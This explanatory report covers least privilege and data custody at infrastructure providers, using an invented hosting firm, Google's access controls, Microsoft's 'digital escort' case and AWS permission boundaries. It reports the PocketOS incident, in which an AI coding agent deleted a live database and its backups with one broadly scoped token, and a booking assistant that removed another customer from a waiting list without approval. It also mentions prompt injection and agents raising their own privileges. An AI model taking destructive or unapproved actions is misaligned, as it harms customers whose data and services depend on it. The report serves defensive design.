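# Least privilege and data custody in infrastructure, from human operators to AI agents

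## The four questions and the terms they rest on

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its current job needs. Data custody means holding and protecting data on behalf of its owner. Both matter most to infrastructure providers, such as web hosts and cloud platforms. These companies run the computing, storage or network systems that other organisations' services and data depend on.

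An infrastructure provider has to settle four questions:

1. Who may act on the systems, and what may each of them do?
2. How does the company record what they did?
3. Who may add new capabilities, such as a tool, a plug-in or a connection to an outside service?
4. How does the company treat the data it holds for customers?

Providers answered the four questions first for human operators, then for programs that use an API (application programming interface, a fixed set of calls that one program can make to another). They are now giving access to AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or deletes a storage volume. In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of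 agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which warns that governance mechanisms for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents.

### Why the questions are harder for a provider

Any company with computers has to answer some version of these questions, but they are harder for a provider. Customers share its systems, so one command can affect many of them at once. The data also belongs to other people, so those who bear a loss had no part in the mistake and often cannot repair it.

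On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, deleted the firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account that some rental companies then could not find records for people who had come to pick up their cars. Railway held the data for PocketOS, which held it for the rental companies, so the loss affected them too.

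Even so, that agent acted with only one customer's access. A provider's own operators often hold permissions that cover multiple customers, so a mistake made with those permissions is not limited to one customer.

### An invented hosting company

Larkmoor Hosting does not exist, and all its figures are made up. It has:

- 5,000 customers, mostly small businesses, which run websites and databases on its servers. Their data sits on ten storage clusters, about 500 customers to a cluster.
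- 40 operators. Of these, 25 answer customers' support requests, and 15 run the servers, storage and network in shifts.
- An automated deployment pipeline, which is a program that takes a customer's new code, builds it and puts it on that customer's servers. The pipeline has one API credential, and with it the pipeline can write to any customer's servers.
- An AI agent that diagnoses failed deployments. When a deployment fails, the agent reads the error log, the configuration and the recent changes, and writes a diagnosis for the operator on duty.

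Larkmoor set the agent up in a hurry and let it use the pipeline's credential, so an agent whose job is to read and explain can also change the servers of all 5,000 customers.

### Principals, credentials, permissions and scope

A principal is any actor that a system can identify and grant permissions to, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". They allowed for a principal used by several people, which today would be a shared account, where the group is accountable but its individual members can't be told apart.

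Larkmoor's agent is not yet a principal. It uses the pipeline's credential, so the systems cannot distinguish it from the pipeline. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

(Lawyers use the word differently. In the law of agency the principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, and *AI Agents are not ready*, which applies that law to AI, follows the legal usage. In computer security the agent is itself a principal.)

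Three more terms go with it:

- A permission is a particular form of access that a principal has, such as permission to read a file as opposed to permission to change it.
- A credential is a secret or signed token that proves to a system which principal is calling. Passwords, keys and API tokens are all credentials.
- Scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. "Read the deployment logs of customer 2317" is a narrow scope. "Write to any server" is a very wide one.

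Permissions and scope can differ. A storage operator at Larkmoor may have permission to delete volumes but spend most of the day using a credential whose scope is read-only. Much of the practical work of least privilege is keeping the scope of the credential in use much narrower than the operator's permissions.

A system can store permissions with the resources or with the principals that use them. In what Saltzer and Schroeder call a list-oriented system, each resource has a list of the principals that may use it. In a ticket-oriented system, each principal holds unforgeable tickets, and anyone who presents a valid ticket gets access. Many API tokens work like tickets, which makes them convenient for programs but dangerous to lose, because a thief needs only the token to get access.

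Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides whether that caller may do what it requested. The two are easy to confuse because a login screen seems to do both. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes authentication as proof that a claimant possesses and controls an account's authenticators, such as a password or cryptographic key. It describes authorizing as deciding to grant access, typically by automatically evaluating the subject's attributes.

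The PocketOS deletion shows why the difference matters. Nothing in Crane's account suggests a forged identity. Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent had tokens with broad permissions across environments, and that Railway's API let one call wipe a volume and its backups without a confirmation. Better authentication would not have prevented the deletion, because the problem was the scope of the agent's access.

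### Five principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder also drew up eight design principles for protecting information. Smith (2012) checked which of them practitioners still followed and restated all eight in modern terms. Five of the principles bear directly on the four questions.

- Least privilege: every program and user works with as few privileges as possible. A support operator at Larkmoor can restart one customer's website but cannot delete a storage volume.
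- Fail-safe defaults: the default is no access, and the system has to grant each access specifically. A new operator's account opens nothing until someone gives it a permission.
- Complete mediation: the system checks access rights every time, and relies as little as possible on an earlier answer. If an operator loses a permission at noon, a command she sends at one minute past noon fails, although she logged in at nine.
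- Separation of privilege: a protected action needs two separate keys. Wiping a storage cluster takes two operators, each with a credential of their own.
- Psychological acceptability: the controls match the user's own picture of what they protect, because people misuse controls that make no sense to them. An operator on call can get temporary access in a minute at 3 a.m., so nobody keeps an administrator password in a drawer.

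The other three principles are simple mechanisms, designs that stay secure when outsiders know them, and as little sharing between users as possible. Smith thought cheap computers had largely removed the need for sharing. Hosting companies are an exception because they make money by putting many customers on the same machines.

In Smith's view, by 2012 least privilege, fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege were thriving, while complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer played a central role. He argued that complete mediation had faded because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each make part of a decision, and no single point has enough information to make all of it. That argument is fair for network traffic but less convincing for the commands that restart a server or delete a volume, because a provider can route those through its own API and check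 every one there.

The Australian Signals Directorate has in effect restored complete mediation to the list. Its guidance describes how an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision when a system evaluates an agent's entitlements only at start-up, and calls for centralised policy decision points to evaluate each action.

Psychological acceptability also matters here, because cumbersome controls annoy the people who set up an AI agent, though not the agent itself. In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates the permissions only at initial deployment. Larkmoor took the same shortcut when it lent out the pipeline's credential.

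### Data owner and data custodian

The data owner decides who may use the data, for what purpose, and when to destroy it. The data custodian holds and protects the data, and may use it only as the owner has agreed.

The *Texas Administrative Code* sets out this division of roles. An information owner establishes the controls for generating, collecting, processing, disseminating and disposing of specified information. An information custodian, which may be a third-party service provider, implements those controls. The rule applies to Texas state bodies. A commercial host's legal duties come from other laws and from its contracts, but it needs the same division of roles.

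Example:

A florist keeps its orders in a database at Larkmoor. The florist decides that its bookkeeper may read the orders and that Larkmoor should delete them after seven years. Larkmoor enforces both decisions and makes the backups. A storage operator at Larkmoor could technically read the database, but has no right to, because the florist has not agreed to that.

Most custody problems begin when a person or agent can use data but has no right to. These problems are easiest to miss when it is unclear who owns the data. Larkmoor clearly owns its server temperature readings, and the florist clearly owns its orders, but ownership of a failed deployment's error log is less clear. Larkmoor's pipeline creates the file, but the florist's code writes to it and may include names, addresses or a password. An agent that treats such logs as Larkmoor's own may well be reading customers' data.

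### Three kinds of actor

The established answers to the four questions depend on assumptions about who is acting.

A company assumes that a human operator's login is used by only one person, that the operator's role predicts what access they need, and that they will probably hesitate before destroying a cluster. The company can also ask the operator afterwards what happened. These assumptions often fail, such as when people share accounts or are tired, but they are reasonable starting points.

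A program with an API credential cannot judge whether an instruction is wrong, so it will carry out a bad one for 5,000 customers. But its behaviour is predictable, because a reviewer can read the code, list the calls it makes, and set the credential's scope to match.

An AI agent breaks both sets of assumptions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from traditional software by their ability to adapt to under-specified instructions. That ability is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that nobody can list the agent's calls in advance. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, the limit on what an agent may try comes from the scope of its goal, not from individual inputs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small example of this difficulty, reported in the news, from August 2026. An AI assistant that booked gym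 classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

An agent also reads text that outsiders wrote, and it may follow instructions in that text (prompt injection). A user with little authority can get an agent with more authority to act for them (the confused deputy problem).

| Question | Human operator | Program with an API credential | AI agent |
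|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The role predicts the access a person needs | The code shows the calls the program can make | The goal does not show in advance which calls the agent will choose |
| Recording | One login stands for one person, who can explain the action | The credential identifies the program, and the code explains the action | An explanation also needs the material the agent had read and the person who set the task |
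| Adding capabilities | People need time to learn a new tool | New behaviour needs new code, which someone can review | The agent can use a new tool at once, and the tool's description affects its choices |
| Customers' data | Training and contracts restrain people, who read slowly | The code handles the fields its author specified | Whatever the agent reads enters the model's working text and can leave through another tool |

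How much of this is new is debatable. The Australian Signals Directorate says that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should secure them within their existing frameworks. NIST takes a similar approach in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) has also asked for comments on how to identify, authorize and audit agents and how to defend against prompt injection. One aim, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is to trace an agent's action to the agent's own identity and then to the human who delegated the permission.

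The case for continuity is good for the mechanisms themselves, since credentials, scopes, approvals and logs work on an agent's calls as they do on anyone else's. Deciding how to set them is difficult because the old settings relied on a person hesitating or a reviewer reading the code. The definitions also partly assume a person. NIST notes that a subject can be a device or a service, but its digital identity guidelines restrict the word to a natural person.

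It also matters what counts as one agent. Chan and colleagues use the term agent instance for a model running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and set of tools. Two instances of the same model can serve different users and behave differently, so they may need different treatment. If twelve deployments fail at Larkmoor on the same evening, twelve instances may be at work, each for a different customer. If they shared a single identity, "the diagnosis agent", each instance would have access to all twelve customers' logs when it needs only one customer's.

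## Limiting what human operators can do

Larkmoor used to give each of its 40 operators permanent administrator rights on every server. This was convenient, but one mistyped command or stolen password could affect all 5,000 customers. Larkmoor took the rights back in six steps:

1. List the actions that each job needs.
2. Group those actions into roles.
3. Replace standing privilege with just-in-time access.
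4. Require a second person for dangerous actions.
5. Send changes through reviewed tools instead of direct logins.
6. Keep an emergency path that raises an alarm when someone uses it.

Honest mistakes are reason enough to limit what operators can do. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) blamed many outages on human error, such as typos or tests accidentally run on live systems. The slides, from a USENIX conference talk, describe an engineer who wants to reboot some servers and delete old data. The engineer writes a quick script that nobody reviews, and a wildcard mistake makes it run on every machine and reach other data too.

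Czapiński and Wolafka work at Google, which has published its procedure in some detail. Its engineers collected their advice in the book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020). The book's chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, covers operators' access. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes the company's controls as of June 2024. These are Google's accounts of itself, so they are better evidence of how the controls work than of how much harm they prevent.

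### Listing the actions

A list of the permissions operators need is best based on their jobs, because people who start from existing permissions tend to justify keeping them. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing down which functions and data each kind of user needs, whether they need to read or change them, and whether they need access permanently or for a limited time. Larkmoor asked its operators what access they needed and also read three months of command logs. Neither source was enough by itself, because operators asked for permissions they had never used and the logs didn't include rare jobs such as restoring a whole cluster.

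The next task is to sort the actions by risk. If a company protects everything equally, either routine work becomes slow or dangerous work is too easy. Larkmoor chose three classes:

- Routine: reading a server's load, or restarting one customer's website.
- Sensitive: reading a customer's files, or changing a customer's configuration.
- Dangerous: deleting a storage volume, changing a whole cluster, or turning off logging.

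Logging is on the list because reducing it is an example of what Barrett and colleagues call infrastructure access, the ability to get around the normal controls. Other examples are changing encryption requirements and logging in directly to a machine. They rate infrastructure access as high risk even where the data is public.

More classes would fit the work better but would be harder to apply consistently. Barrett and colleagues think two or three may be enough for some systems, while others need a central inventory that programs can read.

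### Grouping actions into roles

A role is a named set of permissions that a company gives to everyone who does the same job. Larkmoor has four roles: support, servers, storage and network. A support operator can read the logs and restart the website of a customer who has an open support request. Anything more needs a separate request.

A few broad roles are easy to manage, but they give some members permissions they never use. Narrow roles fit better, but Larkmoor could end up with more roles than operators. Barrett and colleagues say a company should always be able to find out whether a given user has access to a given piece of data, and who else has access to it. If Larkmoor needs a day to find that out, its roles are too complicated for its tools.

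Roles also need testing. Barrett and colleagues suggest writing test scenarios for each role, along with their expected results, and running them before a change takes effect. For example, Larkmoor's test account for the support role tries to read one customer's logs, read 500 customers' logs at once, and delete a volume. Only the first attempt should succeed.

Permissions also build up as people change jobs. An operator who moves from storage to networking may keep the storage role for years. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege* advises comparing each user's roles with the access their job needs. It also advises giving administrators a separate account for administrative work, so they are less likely to do something sensitive by mistake.

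Strict limits are not worthwhile everywhere. Barrett and colleagues favour letting engineers read most source code, because engineers learn from it and fix bugs outside their own area, and because bad code is harder to hide when many people can see it.

### Replacing standing privilege with just-in-time access

Even a good role gives its members standing privilege, which means they hold its permissions all the time. With just-in-time access, an operator requests a permission for a stated purpose and loses it after a short time.

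Google calls its version access on demand. An operator is an "eligible" member of a role, but eligibility alone gives no privileges. To use the role, the operator requests temporary membership and gives a business reason, and another authorized person approves the request. According to Google Cloud, the membership typically lasts less than a day.

A rough measure of the benefit is the number of privilege-hours, meaning hours in a year during which someone holds administrator rights. Larkmoor's 40 operators each held them for all 8,760 hours of the year:

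40 × 8,760 = 350,400 privilege-hours

Suppose each operator needs the rights for two hours a month:

40 × 2 × 12 = 960 privilege-hours

That is a reduction of 99.7%, but the risk does not fall by 99.7%, for several reasons.

The main one is that the figure ignores how much damage one hour permits. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Larkmoor can account for part of this by multiplying the hours by the number of customers that an operator can affect:

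| Arrangement | Privilege-hours a year | Customers within reach | Customer-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rights on everything | 350,400 | 5,000 | 1,752,000,000 |
| Just-in-time rights on everything | 960 | 5,000 | 4,800,000 |
| Just-in-time rights on one cluster | 960 | 500 | 480,000 |
| Just-in-time rights on one customer's systems | 960 | 1 | 960 |

Narrowing the grant from everything to one customer's systems divides the exposure by 5,000, while making the grant temporary divides it by 365. Even in the last column, an hour of reading files counts the same as an hour of deleting them.

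The 960 hours are also the most dangerous. An operator who mistypes a command while repairing a cluster has administrator rights under either arrangement. Just-in-time access mainly helps against stolen passwords and commands that an operator runs by accident during other work. It helps less against a thief who can request access in the operator's name, unless someone checks the request.

Finally, the calculation assumes that grants end when the work does. If the two hours of work are split into two one-hour tasks and each grant lasts eight hours, the total is 7,680 instead of 960. Shorter grants reduce the total, but they may expire in the middle of a repair.

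The main objection to just-in-time access is that it slows down incident response. If a cluster fails at 3 a.m. and approval takes ten minutes, 500 customers are offline for ten minutes longer. Barrett and colleagues mention the alternative of granting access by schedule, so that operators hold the role while they are on call. If Larkmoor always has one operator on call with administrator rights, that alone adds up to 8,760 privilege-hours a year, about nine times the 960. Scheduled access may still be worth it for restarting servers, but not for deleting volumes, which is rarely urgent.

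An operator's stated reason for access helps only if someone can check it. Barrett and colleagues prefer a reference to a ticket or incident over free text, because software can check that the ticket exists and concerns the right customer. A stricter version also requires the customer to approve the access.

### Requiring a second person

Under what Google calls multi-party authorization, one person requests an action or a grant of access, and another authorized person must approve it before it takes effect. This catches some mistakes and prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen account, from acting alone. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google Cloud says the requester must also refer to an ongoing emergency.

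The company can have the second person approve either a grant of access or each specific action. Approving a grant ("make Priya a storage administrator until 6 a.m.") lets her work without further interruption, but the approver does not know what she will do with the access. Approving an action ("delete volume 8841, which belongs to customer 2317") interrupts her each time, but the approver can check the volume number. Barrett and colleagues prefer approving specific actions where possible, and reserve grants for unusual work that has no dedicated tool.

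Larkmoor requires one approval to grant the storage role and another for each dangerous action during the grant. Routine actions need no approval, because an operator who has to approve fifty restarts a night will stop reading the requests.

It also matters who approves a request. A teammate understands the work but may not want to refuse a friend. Barrett and colleagues also warn about other social pressure, such as when the request comes from a manager or someone standing at the approver's desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. They say a company should make sure that people can say no before it builds such a system.

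Another weakness is that both people may use the same kind of company computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the requester also confirm on a secured phone. That confirmation doesn't stop a dishonest requester, who will just give it, so a company still needs the second person.

### Replacing direct logins with reviewed tools

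Operators have traditionally managed servers through SSH, a program for logging in to a remote machine and typing commands. Once logged in, an operator can do anything the account permits. A company that gives someone SSH access to restart a web server usually also lets them stop it permanently, read its data or install another program.

The alternative is a tool that does one job. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a company that has to send a configuration file to all its web servers. If the program that sends the file logs in over SSH, a bug in it can take down every server, and anyone who steals its credential controls them all. The company can instead restrict the credential to running one short script on each server. The script accepts a configuration file, checks it, and restarts the web server.

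An attacker could still send a harmful configuration through the script. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that a separate system sign each file, so that an attacker who controls the sending program cannot forge one. They also suggest a separate rate limiter to stop a faulty program from changing every server at once.

Google applies the same approach to its live systems under the name Zero Touch Prod. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, every change must come from automation, be checked by software beforehand, or go through an audited emergency mechanism. Google engineers writing for USENIX describe two tools for the automation. Prodspec describes how a service should be set up, and Annealing changes the live systems until they match that description.

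Google uses safe proxies for work that still needs a person. A safe proxy is a program that accepts a fixed set of commands and runs them on the operator's behalf. It can list resource use without approval but require a second person's approval before deleting files. Teams that cannot know in advance which commands they will need can run other commands through a similar proxy once another authorized person has approved them.

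These tools take time to build and maintain, and they cover only the problems somebody expected. Google Cloud says SSH lasted so long at Google because engineers sometimes need direct access to find a fault, they learn how the systems work by using it, and the higher-level tools may not be available in a disaster. Larkmoor cannot build a tool for every task, so it started with the ten commands its operators used most. The other commands go through a proxy, where a colleague approves each one.

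The tools also need protection, because an operator who could change the volume-deletion tool without review could remove its limits. Google uses Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is the system that runs programs across its machines) to check that software comes from code that a colleague has reviewed. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can slow early development, and that some workloads must always run without it.

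### Keeping an emergency path

All these controls depend on an authorization system that can fail. A bad update might make it deny access to everyone, including the people who could repair it. For such failures, Barrett and colleagues recommend a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. They advise monitoring every use, testing the mechanism regularly, and restricting it to the team that keeps the service running.

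If emergency access is too easy, operators will use it whenever approval is slow, and the alarm will no longer indicate an emergency. Making it too hard will prolong outages while someone looks for a key. Google's teams may review the past week's emergency uses at a team meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice an odd request, and repeated emergency use often means that a normal tool is missing.

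Google has tightened this step the most since the book came out. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Google was still working towards removing direct human access. By June 2024, according to Google Cloud, most staff had no SSH access to live machines, and even emergency access to the most security-critical services needed another person's approval. The one exception is for when Google has locked itself out. It keeps the SSH keys for that case offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole of any session that uses them. Google Cloud says some services need more time to reach this level.

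Larkmoor keeps two emergency keys in sealed boxes at two sites. Opening a box alerts the head of operations and everyone on duty, and on the next working day the team reviews what happened. Operators don't need permission to open a box, because the keys are meant to be usable when nobody can give it. Every three months, Larkmoor opens a box to check that the key and the alarm work.

Smaller companies usually adopt these controls in stages. In slides on a "cloud access maturity journey", ramimacisabird puts team-based roles and just-in-time access at the stage a company reaches by the time it has about 500 engineers, and guarded internal tools and Zero Touch Prod later. Larkmoor is early by that schedule, but the number of engineers is a poor guide for a hosting company, because even a small team can affect thousands of customers.

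### Microsoft's digital escorts

Approval by a second person is useful only if that person can judge what they are approving. In July 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported on a large arrangement in which many of the approvers could not.

The US Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft, which sold it cloud services, relied on engineers around the world, including in China. From about 2016, Microsoft used "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances, to act as intermediaries between those engineers and the department's systems. The systems held sensitive data below the "classified" level, including material that directly supports military operations.

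A session began when an engineer opened a ticket and an escort picked it up. The two then met on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's cloud. One escort told ProPublica that a team of about 50 at a contractor, Insight Global, handled hundreds of such interactions a month with engineers in China.

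Escorts could see whether an engineer was about to view a password or customer data, and they could end a session and report it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said this was their main job. Many could not tell what the engineers' commands would do. Erickson said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea", although he thought it could disrupt only a limited range of systems. A current escort said that escorts "really can't tell" what the engineers intend.

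Hiring practices help explain this. An Insight Global advertisement required a security clearance but listed technical skills only as preferred. The pay was $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*. In its guidance on maintenance work, NIST had already said that escorts should be "technically qualified" as well as cleared.

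Microsoft answered that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it had other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal process for reviewing requests, called Lockbox. It declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so that part of its defence is hard to assess. The engineers had no direct access in the sense that they typed nothing into the government's systems themselves, but if an escort pastes in commands without understanding them, the engineer still decides what runs. ProPublica said it was difficult to know whether any escorted engineer had ever carried out an attack.

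Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. The plan described screened operators escorting "non-screened personnel", but did not mention foreign engineers or China.

The government and Microsoft responded over the following months:

- In July 2025 Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to support the department's cloud services, as Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025) reported.
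- In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation into its engineers in China, and an outside audit of the escort programme, according to ProPublica.
- In September the department changed its rules. ProPublica reported that only staff from "non-adversarial countries" could work on its cloud systems, that escorts had to be technically qualified in the system concerned, and that logs had to identify both people and the commands.
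- In December a defence law made the ban on adversarial countries statutory. When ProPublica asked about the investigation and the audit that month, the department did not comment.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), written before the president signed it, describes a ban on citizens of the countries concerned, even when a US citizen supervises them. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people located in those countries. Only the first description would cover a Chinese citizen who works in the United States.

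Banning engineers by country removes those the department trusts least, but it does not make escorts better at reading commands. The September rule on qualifications addresses that, though it is demanding. The serving escort told ProPublica that the work was too varied for anyone to be trained in all of it. Smaller tools would also help, because an escort with modest skills can check a request to restart one named server much more easily than they can check a script.

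## Limiting what an API credential can do

Larkmoor's deployment pipeline can write to the servers of all 5,000 customers. It runs day and night with nobody there to check each command, so most of the limits on it have to come from its API credential.

### How a program proves who it is

A program usually proves its identity by sending a credential with every request. Suppose the florist uploads new code for its website. The pipeline and Larkmoor's API then go through five steps:

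1. The pipeline sends a request, such as "write these files to the florist's server", and attaches its credential.
2. The API checks that the credential is genuine, either by looking it up in a database or by verifying a digital signature on it.
3. The API works out which principal the credential belongs to and checks that it has not expired. This completes authentication.
4. For authorization, the API compares the request with the credential's scope, to see whether it covers this operation on this customer's server.
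5. If it does, the API carries out the request and logs it. If not, the API refuses.

If the scope is wide enough, the authorization step stops almost nothing. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, described how the API of his employer, Railway, had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". (A mutation is a call that changes something.)

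Most API credentials are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, so a company has to think about where it keeps a credential as well as what the credential permits.

### Four kinds of credential

A long-lived key is a string of random characters that works until somebody deletes it. It is the easiest kind of credential to set up, because a developer can paste it into a file and forget it. But people copy such files to laptops, backups and chat messages, and the key works from every copy.

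A short-lived token expires by itself, so a thief who finds last week's token in an old log can't use it. For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends tokens that last 15 to 60 minutes. But the program still needs a way to get its next token, and if it uses a long-lived key for that, the thief will look for the key instead.

Workload identity removes that key. The platform that starts a program can identify it and certify that identity. Larkmoor's server platform gives the pipeline a signed statement of its identity, which the pipeline exchanges for a short-lived token, so there is no lasting secret to store. This only works where a platform can certify the program's identity, which is often not possible on a developer's laptop. It also doesn't protect against someone who can run their own code inside the pipeline, because the platform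 will certify that code too.

OAuth is a standard way for a user to give an application some of their access without giving it their password. To let an outside service monitor its website, the florist approves the service's request on a consent screen, and the service receives a token limited to what the florist approved. Railway offers three levels of access, viewer, member and admin, and the user picks which workspaces or projects to share. An application cannot get a higher level than the user's own role. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour, but an application can ask for a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without involving the user again.

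| Credential | What the program has to store | How long a stolen copy works | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The key | Until someone deletes it | Older tools that support nothing else |
| Short-lived token | The token, and some means of getting the next one | Minutes or hours | Single jobs |
| Workload identity | No lasting secret | Until the current token expires | Programs on the company's own platform |
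| OAuth grant | An access token and often a refresh token | An hour at Railway, or longer if the thief also has the refresh token | Applications that act for a user |

The kinds overlap, since workload identity and OAuth both usually produce short-lived tokens.

Short-lived tokens are better in most respects, but they can be slower to cancel. Deleting a Railway API token disables it immediately. Withdrawing an OAuth grant disables the refresh token immediately, but access tokens already issued can keep working for up to an hour. This falls short of complete mediation, because the API is still relying on an earlier authorization decision.

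Larkmoor replaced the pipeline's key with workload identity and a new token for each deployment. This limits how long a stolen token is useful, but the token's scope still determines what the pipeline can do during a deployment.

### Operation, resource and environment

A company can narrow a scope in three ways:

- By operation: the credential can restart a website but not delete a storage volume.
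- By resource: it works on the florist's server but on no other customer's.
- By environment: it works in staging, a copy of a service that developers use for testing, but not in production, the live service that customers use.

APIs differ in the ways they let you limit a credential. Akamai's *Delete a volume* page lists the scope that a token needs for that call, "volumes:read_write". A token without it can't delete a volume, even if it has other scopes. The scope is still fairly coarse, because its name suggests that any token allowed to change a volume can also delete one.

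When an API doesn't offer the scope a company needs, the company can often compensate by giving the broad credential to a small program of its own, like Google's safe proxies. The credential is safer there, but somebody has to protect and maintain the program.

### Writing a policy from the logs

Few people can say from memory which operations a program needs, but one way to find out is to look at what it has done. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reads the log of an account's API calls and drafts a matching policy (the list of permissions attached to a principal).

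Larkmoor did this by hand. Its API has 200 permissions, one for each operation, and the pipeline's credential had all of them.

1. It collected 90 days of log entries for the credential, from July to September.
2. It removed the diagnosis agent's calls. The agent had been borrowing the credential, and Larkmoor could only separate the two because the agent runs on a machine of its own, whose address is in the log.
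3. It listed the different permissions that the remaining calls needed. There were 14.
4. The server team read the list. A log shows what a program did, including anything it should not have done, so a permission's presence there is no proof that the program needs it.
5. For two weeks, the API recorded every request that the new policy would refuse, but still carried it out.
6. On 19 October, the API began to refuse them.

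The pipeline had used 14 of 200 permissions, or 7%, so Larkmoor took away the other 186. That sounds like most of the job. But the pipeline could still use all 14 on every customer's servers, in staging and in production. Counting each combination of permission, customer and environment separately gives a better idea of what remained:

| Scope of the credential | Permissions | Customers | Environments | Combinations |
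|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 5,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Policy from the logs | 14 | 5,000 | 2 | 140,000 |
| One customer per token | 14 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| One customer and one environment per token | 14 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Limiting the token to one customer restricts it far more than removing the unused permissions does. It is also safer, because the pipeline always has a record of whose code it is deploying, while the list of 14 permissions is a guess about future needs based on three months of use.

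The guess was wrong. On 2 January each year, the pipeline deletes old builds (the finished packages of customers' code) to free disk space. That job needs two permissions the pipeline uses for nothing else, so they were not in the log. The API refused the job, and nobody noticed because no customer was waiting for it. Three weeks later the disk was full and no customer could deploy.

This is likely to happen with any yearly job. If the 90 days could fall anywhere in the year, the chance that they include the day of the job is:

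90 ÷ 365 ≈ 25%

A 90-day log misses a yearly job about three times out of four. A full year of logs would include it, but the provider would have to keep them that long, and a policy based on them would also include permissions for work that ended ten months ago. Reading the pipeline's code and its list of scheduled jobs would have revealed the problem with much less effort. An ordinary program behaves more predictably than an AI agent, and Larkmoor had not taken advantage of that.

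The operator on duty saw a permission error at 3 a.m. The quickest repair was to give the pipeline all 200 permissions back, which could have been worse than the full disk. AWS lists this as a common mistake, where people expand permissions in response to errors without investigating and never remove them. Larkmoor's operator added only the two missing permissions. The company then moved them to a separate credential that works on the first three days of January.

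AWS also recommends a quarterly review to remove permissions that a program no longer uses. Such a review is sensible for most permissions, but it would remove the yearly job's permissions again each spring. Larkmoor therefore records why each rarely used permission exists and who asked for it, and the reviewers ask that person before removing it.

### A ceiling that later grants cannot exceed

Policies are easy to widen, and people usually do it in a hurry. AWS therefore recommends a second limit, called a permissions boundary. It sets the maximum permissions a principal can have, whatever anyone later adds to the policy, but grants none itself.

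If *P* is the set of permissions in the policy and *B* is the set inside the boundary, the principal can use only the permissions that are in both:

*E* = *P* ∩ *B*

Larkmoor set a boundary of 30 permissions for the pipeline. It includes the 14, the two for the January job, and others that a deployment pipeline might reasonably need. It excludes deleting a storage volume, turning off logging, and changing anybody's permissions.

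- On an ordinary day the policy has 14 permissions, all inside the boundary, so the pipeline can use 14.
- If an operator panics and grants all 200, the pipeline can use 30.

The boundary is useful only if the people who grant permissions in a hurry can't also change it. At Larkmoor, changing it takes two operators. The pipeline must not be able to change it either. AWS warns that an agent that can create or modify policies can otherwise raise its own privileges. An ordinary program that an attacker has taken over can do the same.

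AWS suggests further limits, including a policy for each session, so that a token for one job carries only that job's permissions, and organisation-wide rules that apply to every account. It also suggests conditions on where and when a credential works, such as only from the company's own network or only at certain hours. These conditions don't change the list of permissions, but they make a stolen token much less useful to someone outside. They help less when the caller is on a machine that the conditions already allow. That would have been the case at PocketOS if Railway had offered such conditions and the firm had allowed its own developers' computers.

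### How the PocketOS deletion happened

The deletion of PocketOS's database involved a long-lived token with a very wide scope, in a file that an AI agent could read. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave the most detailed account. He wrote it about a day afterwards, while he was still angry and did not know whether he would get the data back. Abdelwahab's account from Railway agrees with his on the main events:

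1. Some time earlier, Crane had created a Railway token to add and remove the web addresses of his firm's services. The token stayed in a file.
2. The agent was working on a routine task in staging. It was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
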